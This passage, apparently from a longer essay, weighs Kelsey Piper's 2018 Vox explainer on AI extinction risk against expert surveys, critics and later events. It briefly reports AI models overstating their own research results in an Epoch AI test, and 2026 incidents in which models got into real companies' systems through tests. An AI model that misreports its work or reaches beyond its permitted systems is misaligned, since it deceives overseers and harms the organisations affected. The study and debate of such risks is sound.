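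The argument holds only if each improvement makes the next one easy enough to keep the process going, and if AI takes over nearly all the work. If AI did nine-tenths of the research instantly, and people did the last tenth at their old pace, research would go only ten times faster.

In all three surveys, the median machine-learning researcher gave a 10 percent chance that AI would become vastly better than humans at everything within two years of surpassing them. Piper thought such a hard takeoff was much more likely, so she was wise to write an article that did not depend on it.

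In November 2026, METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, for which it had access to Anthropic's internal data. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, and that most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't examine it.

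In October 2026, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, gave models a harder task. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, it asked them to invent a training method as good as a recent human one they had not seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 percent of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2 percent, and both overstated their results. So AI now speeds up AI research considerably, but it had not yet replaced the people who come up with the ideas. This is almost the reverse of the engineer Piper imagined, because the models became good at many other things before they became good at inventing ways to train AI.

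### What Turing and Good can prove

Piper quotes Good and his wartime colleague Alan Turing partly to answer the charge that AI risk is a Silicon Valley story, and their views are strong evidence against it. Turing expected machines to "take control" at some stage. Good began his 1965 paper by saying that human survival depended on building an ultraintelligent machine soon, but near the end of his life he wrote that "survival" should probably be replaced by "extinction". Piper also told Wiblin and Harris that, according to polls, people in Silicon Valley were less worried than the general public.

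Piper handles both quotations a little carelessly. She attributes Turing's remark to the paper that introduced the Turing test, but it comes from a talk he gave in 1951. She also quotes Good's claim that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, but leaves out the condition at the end of his sentence, that the machine be docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control. Including that condition would have helped her case.

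Their early concern shows that the idea is old and that serious people held it. It is weak evidence that they were right and no evidence about timing, since neither man had seen a system anything like the ones now in question.

### The comparison with climate change

Piper's boldest claim about expert opinion is that most AI experts see AI as a much larger extinction risk than climate change. Her only support is that existential-risk analysts think climate change is unlikely to kill everyone. Grace and colleagues did not ask about climate change when they surveyed AI researchers in 2016.

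The claim may still be true. If the typical AI researcher gives AI a 5 percent chance of an outcome as bad as extinction, and agrees with the risk analysts about the climate, then that researcher considers AI the larger extinction risk. But Piper offers no evidence that AI researchers agree with the risk analysts about the climate. We can't assume the two groups share the same views, since the existential-risk community's 2026 median for AI was 25 percent. Piper could have safely attributed the comparison to people who study existential risk.

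### Whether skeptics and believers differ only over timing

Piper's article suggests that the two camps are closer than they look, and she told Wiblin and Harris that neither denied there was a problem. Experts, she said, tended to think either that the problem was important and people should be working on it, or that general AI was so far away, and its form so uncertain, that work now would achieve nothing.

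The 2016 survey gives good support to Piper's conclusion that researchers found the danger plausible but saw little point in tackling it yet. Grace and colleagues showed researchers Russell's argument that a highly advanced AI would pursue exactly what people asked for instead of what they wanted. Seventy percent called this at least a moderately important problem, but 63 percent thought it less valuable to work on at that time than other problems in the field. Slate Star Codex, a blog with many readers in effective altruism, drew much the same conclusion as Piper.

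But the surveys also show that respondents disagree about what advanced machines would do, apart from when they might arrive. When Grace and colleagues asked about good and bad outcomes, they told respondents to assume that machines better than humans at every task would exist at some point. In 2023, about 42 percent of respondents still put the chance of an extremely bad outcome below 5 percent, while one in ten put it at 25 percent or more.

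Yann LeCun fits Piper's account only in part. She quotes him describing an AI uprising as "very unlikely and very far in the future", and his claim that it is unlikely doesn't depend on when general AI arrives. His dispute with Russell over survival drives wasn't about timing either.

The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made a more developed case for this skepticism in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They expect AI to change society over decades, as electricity did, because organizations adopt new tools slowly even when the tools improve quickly. They also reject the idea that a very capable machine would be likely to escape control. They argue that a system would have to prove itself in less important decisions before anyone trusted it with important ones, and that a machine that took its instructions with disastrous literalness would fail. The hacking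 incidents of 2026 complicate both sides' arguments. The bad behavior appeared during testing, but the models got into real companies' systems through the tests themselves.

Experts may disagree partly because some are unfamiliar with the arguments. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) surveyed 111 AI experts and found two broad outlooks, one treating AI as a tool people can control and the other as an agent they may be unable to control. Only 21 percent had heard of instrumental convergence, and the least worried were the least familiar with such ideas. But people who are already worried have more reason to read about AI safety, so this doesn't show that reading more would make the others worry.

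### How many people should work on it

Piper's figure of about 50 full-time researchers in technical AI safety is long out of date. Stephen McAleese's *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* estimated about 600, plus about 500 in related work such as policy.

People can support having such researchers without putting AI ahead of malaria or climate change. Piper told Wiblin and Harris that Dylan Matthews, a former skeptic, already thought that lots of things deserve some resources. She said someone who starts from that view needs only a clearer picture of the danger and of why resources would be useful now. This argument was strong when there were 50 researchers. With 600, anyone who wants the field to keep growing has to show what the next few hundred people would accomplish, or why AI should come before other problems after all.

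## How the article was received

People who worked on AI safety soon praised the article. Rohin Shah, who wrote a weekly digest of AI safety research, recommended it in his Christmas issue, *Alignment Newsletter 38* (2018). He called it "understandable while being technically accurate" and thought it would probably become his default introduction for newcomers. Shah read the technical papers every week, so he would probably have noticed if Piper had misrepresented them. But he was not a neutral judge, because he was a doctoral student at CHAI, the Berkeley center whose researchers Piper had quoted. CHAI had already claimed some influence on the article, and four months later it publicized his newsletter in *Rohin Shah Publishes One Year Retrospective on the Alignment Newsletter* (2019).

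The article also circulated in the effective altruism movement. The *EA Newsletter* of January 8, 2019, which went to 50,914 subscribers, linked to it. Robert Wiblin told Piper in their podcast interview that it was one of the best articles she had written. Julia Galef also interviewed her that spring, for Rationally Speaking's *Big picture journalism* (2019), where they discussed why people disagree about AI risk. In November 2020 the EA Handbook, a collection of introductory readings, added the article to its chapter on AI. The wiki entry *Kelsey Piper* on the EA Forum, the movement's main discussion site, describes it as a rigorous yet accessible introduction that many people have praised.

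Most of this praise came from people who already took the danger seriously. They could judge whether Piper had explained their argument correctly, but their approval is poor evidence that she persuaded doubters. The critical blog post from Utrecht is more useful in that respect because it exposed a gap in her evidence.

None of the five reader comments under the Handbook entry, all from the summer of 2025, discusses the article's argument. Piper wrote the article for people who knew nothing about the subject, but two readers complained that they couldn't finish it without a Vox subscription. Others posted a link to an archived copy.

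Piper did not expect one article to change many minds. She told Wiblin that very few complicated ideas stick after a single short piece. She hoped instead to change how people react when a friend or relative decides to work on AI safety. Someone who had already heard the case might say it sounded important, rather than think of a "weird Silicon Valley, apocalypse cult thing". An explainer could plausibly have this effect, though Piper admitted it would be very hard to measure. In her talk a year after Future Perfect's launch, Piper said that its more popular articles reached millions of people and that AI "does pretty well", but she gave no figure for this article.

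### Dylan Matthews in 2015

The best-known skeptic Piper is supposed to have persuaded is her colleague Dylan Matthews, the co-founder of Future Perfect. In the summer of 2015, Matthews attended the Effective Altruism Global conference at Google's campus in Mountain View. He thought the movement was mainly concerned with malaria nets and farm animals, and was taken aback to find most people there talking about AI. He wrote about his worries for Vox, and NextBillion, a site about business and development, ran an excerpt as *I spent a weekend at Google talking with nerds about charity* (2015). Matthews argued that work on AI risk was self-serving and self-defeating, and that the case for it relied on multiplying tiny probabilities by enormous gains.

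Matthews called the concern about AI self-serving, meaning that computer science majors had "convinced each other" that computer science research was the best way to save the world. Wiblin (2015), in *No, CS majors didn't delude themselves*, answered that the first people to adopt the view were more often mathematicians, philosophers or interdisciplinary researchers. Ryan Carey, another effective altruist, complained in *A response to Matthews on AI Risk* (2015) that critics accused worried computer scientists of promoting themselves and called everyone else who worried uninformed. Some of the computer scientists had also entered the field because they were already worried, the reverse of the order Matthews suggested. These are good replies to a claim about motives, although a group with mixed backgrounds can still talk itself into a belief.

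Matthews called the work self-defeating because he could think of few ways to tackle the problem besides more AI research, which might bring the catastrophe closer. Carey replied that people could also brief politicians and forecast the technology's progress, and that the main aim had long been to make safety techniques advance faster than capability. Carey described the plan accurately but did not establish whether anyone could carry it out.

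### The argument from tiny probabilities

For the third charge, Matthews used Nick Bostrom's estimate that the future could hold 10<sup>52</sup> human lives of 100 years each, if people spread to other solar systems and learned to run human minds on computers. If giving $1,000 to MIRI cut the chance of extinction by 10<sup>-17</sup>, it would save 10<sup>52</sup> × 10<sup>-17</sup> = 10<sup>35</sup> lives on average. If it cut the chance by 10<sup>-65</sup>, it would save 10<sup>-13</sup> of a life, a terrible use of the money. Matthews said nobody understood the risk well enough to tell which figure was right.

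Scott Alexander, who wrote the blog Slate Star Codex, answered in *Stop Adding Zeroes* (2015) that the smaller figure could be ruled out. He invented a story in which a researcher is about to switch on a dangerous AI when a tornado carries him off. A meteorite hits him, terrorists blow up the building he lands on, and a newspaper falls on his face. It reports that Trump and Sanders have tied for the presidency and that he has won the lottery for the second time running. Alexander estimated the probability of all this at about 10<sup>-65</sup>. It is hard to believe that AI safety research is that unlikely to prevent a disaster.

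Alexander was right that Matthews's number was unreasonable, but Matthews still had good reason to distrust the calculation. With 10<sup>52</sup> lives at stake, a donation saves at least one life on average if its chance of preventing extinction is above 10<sup>-52</sup>. By Alexander's standard, almost any plan has a better chance than that, even a very bad one. The calculation therefore can't help a donor choose between good and bad plans to prevent extinction, though it ranks nearly all of them above malaria nets.

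Carey's better answer was that the case for AI safety did not need tiny probabilities. He noted that Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's founder, had originally described this kind of reasoning, called Pascal's Mugging, as an unsolved puzzle and not as a guide to action. Carey also quoted Wiblin's comparison with election campaigns. A volunteer has between a 1 in 100,000 and a 1 in 10,000,000 chance of swinging a US presidential election, and nobody calls volunteering irrational for that reason. If the chance of doing useful safety research is similar, the lives of people already on Earth are enough to justify some of it. But one commenter who had been at the conference told Carey that people there did argue from tiny probabilities, so Matthews had reported a weak argument that he actually heard, though Piper's 2018 conclusion did not depend on it.

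Other effective altruists were more welcoming. *Effective altruism is a big tent* called Matthews's article well worth reading and said the movement should take his criticisms seriously.

### What changed his mind

The *EA Newsletter* reported in January 2019 that Matthews had read Piper's article and changed his mind. Piper claimed less. When Wiblin asked her about Matthews's change of view, she said, "I think the piece was part of it." She thought he had never been as far from her position as his public skepticism implied. She believed her argument that more powerful systems would scale up the failures of existing ones was new to him. Wiblin, too, thought Matthews might have changed his mind only in subtle ways. Matthews had helped to found a section that covered threats to humanity, and he worked beside Piper while she wrote, so his case is weak evidence of how an ordinary skeptical reader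 responded.

In 2026 Matthews published a much fuller retraction, *The AI people have been right a lot*. He writes that it is "extremely, extremely obvious that I was wrong" in 2015. He had assumed that if AI were so important, mainstream computer scientists, banks and insurers would be preparing for it. He had also disliked anything resembling futurism. Three people he met at the conference had since done important work. Chris Olah more or less founded the field that studies the inner workings of neural networks, and co-founded Anthropic. Amanda Askell shaped the personality of Claude, Anthropic's AI model. Buck Shlegeris started Redwood Research, a technical safety group.

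Matthews never mentions Piper or her article. He is writing about his mistake in 2015 and what happened to the technology afterward, so the omission doesn't mean that the article had no effect on him. But he attributes his change of mind to the progress of AI and the record of the people who predicted it. The newsletter credited her article with changing his mind, but Piper, who worked with him, claimed only part of the credit, so it would be an overstatement to say that the article converted him.

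He also concedes less than his title suggests. His evidence is mostly about how fast AI would improve and how much companies would spend on it, and someone who forecasts those well may still be wrong about extinction. For instance, he cites Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 projection of $520 billion in AI infrastructure investment for 2026, when the actual figure was on track for $650 billion to $700 billion.

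He also doesn't return to the charge that safety work defeats itself, which looks stronger now than it did in 2015. He cites Olah's part in founding Anthropic as evidence that the worriers were right to bet on AI. But Anthropic also builds some of the world's most capable models, and METR found that its progress had sped up. People who feared AI helped to build it, much as Matthews had warned. They may still have made it safer than it would have been without them, but he doesn't try to show that in his essay.

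### Money and allegiance

Effective altruists themselves asked whether the Rockefeller Foundation's money influenced what Future Perfect covered. Piper said that without grants, Vox had planned to keep the writing team but would probably have moved it toward subjects that drew more readers, such as AI and plant-based meat. Articles on global health usually reached only the 10,000 or so people who read nearly everything the section published. So the grant probably did more to protect coverage of global health than to promote alarm about AI.

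Loyalty to the movement is a more serious concern. Piper insisted that Future Perfect was free to report critically. She said it recommended the charity evaluator GiveWell but would cover it in detail if it turned out to be "fraudulently buying yachts". Yet she looked for story ideas in the movement's forums and Facebook groups, and invited its members to email her if an article on a sensitive subject such as AI seemed likely to do more harm than good. A political reporter who asked one party's members for such guidance would struggle to seem independent.

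Matthews acknowledged part of the problem in a 2022 Vox article, writing that he found it "somewhat hard to write dispassionately about this movement". A forum post, *How effective altruism went from a niche movement*, quotes the article at length. By 2026 he had left journalism and was working for the former Open Philanthropy, whose money Piper had said Vox would probably refuse. His move shows how close the section's founders were to the institutions they covered, though it doesn't discredit his earlier reporting.

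Readers can check Piper's arguments whatever her loyalties are, but allegiance might affect which claims a writer and her editors fail to question. The article overstates the danger or the evidence for it in three places: an unsupported claim about what AI experts think of climate change, the treatment of glitches in games as evidence of self-preservation, and the original line about ending all life on earth. But Piper also hurt her own case by leaving out Good's condition that the machine be docile, so carelessness explains the errors at least as well as bias does.

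### Can publicity do harm?

Some critics say that talk of extinction distracts people from the harm AI does now. Piper answered this in the article by treating biased software as an early case of the same problem. But she told Wiblin that the fear of self-driving cars running over someone's grandmother was a different kind of problem, and that using it to win support for AI safety would be misleading. Her comparison with climate researchers who deal only with current droughts and fires still implies that more people should work on the future danger, and some of them would have to come from other work. Despite her good intentions, readers who worry about extinction may also come to care less about biased software.

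In her 2019 talk, Piper described another way publicity could backfire. Many people believe that tech companies will do something stupid with AI and that governments should regulate them first. Piper wanted to convey the harder idea that any developer, including a government or a nonprofit, will run into technical problems that could end badly even under rules that look very cautious. If journalists persuaded the public of the simpler story, they might use up public support on the wrong measures.

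Piper also tried not to encourage an arms race. She told Wiblin in 2019 that she avoided presenting AI as the technology that would end death and colonize the galaxy, partly because she wasn't comfortable predicting such things. Wiblin thought Vox was only a very small part of that discussion anyway.

In 2026 a reader responding to Matthews's essay made a harsher charge against the wider AI safety movement. The reader suggested that its early members may have started the AI race sooner and made it more intense by getting future AI leaders obsessed with the technology, introducing DeepMind's founders to each other and helping OpenAI get started. The reader admitted not having looked into the history. Even if the charge is true, it has little to do with Piper, since both companies existed well before December 2018. Another reader doubted that the movement had been needed to spread the idea,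 because films such as *The Terminator* had done that decades earlier.

### Piper's later writing on AI risk

Vox continued to use the article as its standard introduction to the topic. Matthew Yglesias interviewed Piper for the podcast episode *An A.I. wrote this title* around the start of the Biden administration. The episode notes listed the article as the only resource, with October 15, 2020 as the date of its latest update. One question for the episode was whether governments should regulate AI research more heavily or ban it, a blunter question than any of the nine Piper had answered in 2018.

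Piper wrote a new explainer for Vox in late 2022, "AI experts are increasingly afraid of what they're creating". A reader recommended it in *New AI risk intro from Vox* as one of the best introductions for people unfamiliar with AI, but objected to the claim that AI could now write essays as well as a typical undergraduate. The source she linked to described only how chatbots could do this in theory.

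By 2025 her tone was much sharper. In 2018 she had asked readers to accept that humanity should do its homework, but now she was accusing particular people of planning something reckless. Her review of Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* appeared in The Argument under the title *If someone builds it, will everyone die?* In it she calls the plan to build a superintelligence that surpasses humanity in every way "ludicrously dangerous" and notes that several chief executives have said they intend to do this. In her view they mostly escape accountability because the idea sounds too absurd to take seriously. She did not simply adopt the book's position, though, and *More Reactions to If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a roundup of responses, places hers among the "guarded positive" ones.

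One reader of The Argument who builds AI agents for a living disagreed with Piper, writing that most of the harm AI does now comes from people and that Yudkowsky considers such harm unimportant. The reader also found it hard to get an agent to do anything complicated without very specific instructions. This was useful evidence about the agents of 2025 but is a poor guide to later ones. In the 2026 hacking incidents, Claude Mythos 5 worked out a complicated attack without any such instructions.

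In December 2025, Piper argued in *Looking back at a year of AI cope and progress* that AI was not slowing down. In April 2026, she discussed the extinction debate again on the podcast episode *Kelsey Piper on Whether AI Will Kill Us All*, along with the risk that AI will make it easier to build destructive bioweapons. In her 2018 article, a machine released the biological weapon. A person who uses AI to make such a weapon is a danger even if instrumental convergence is wrong and the machine does exactly what its user wants.
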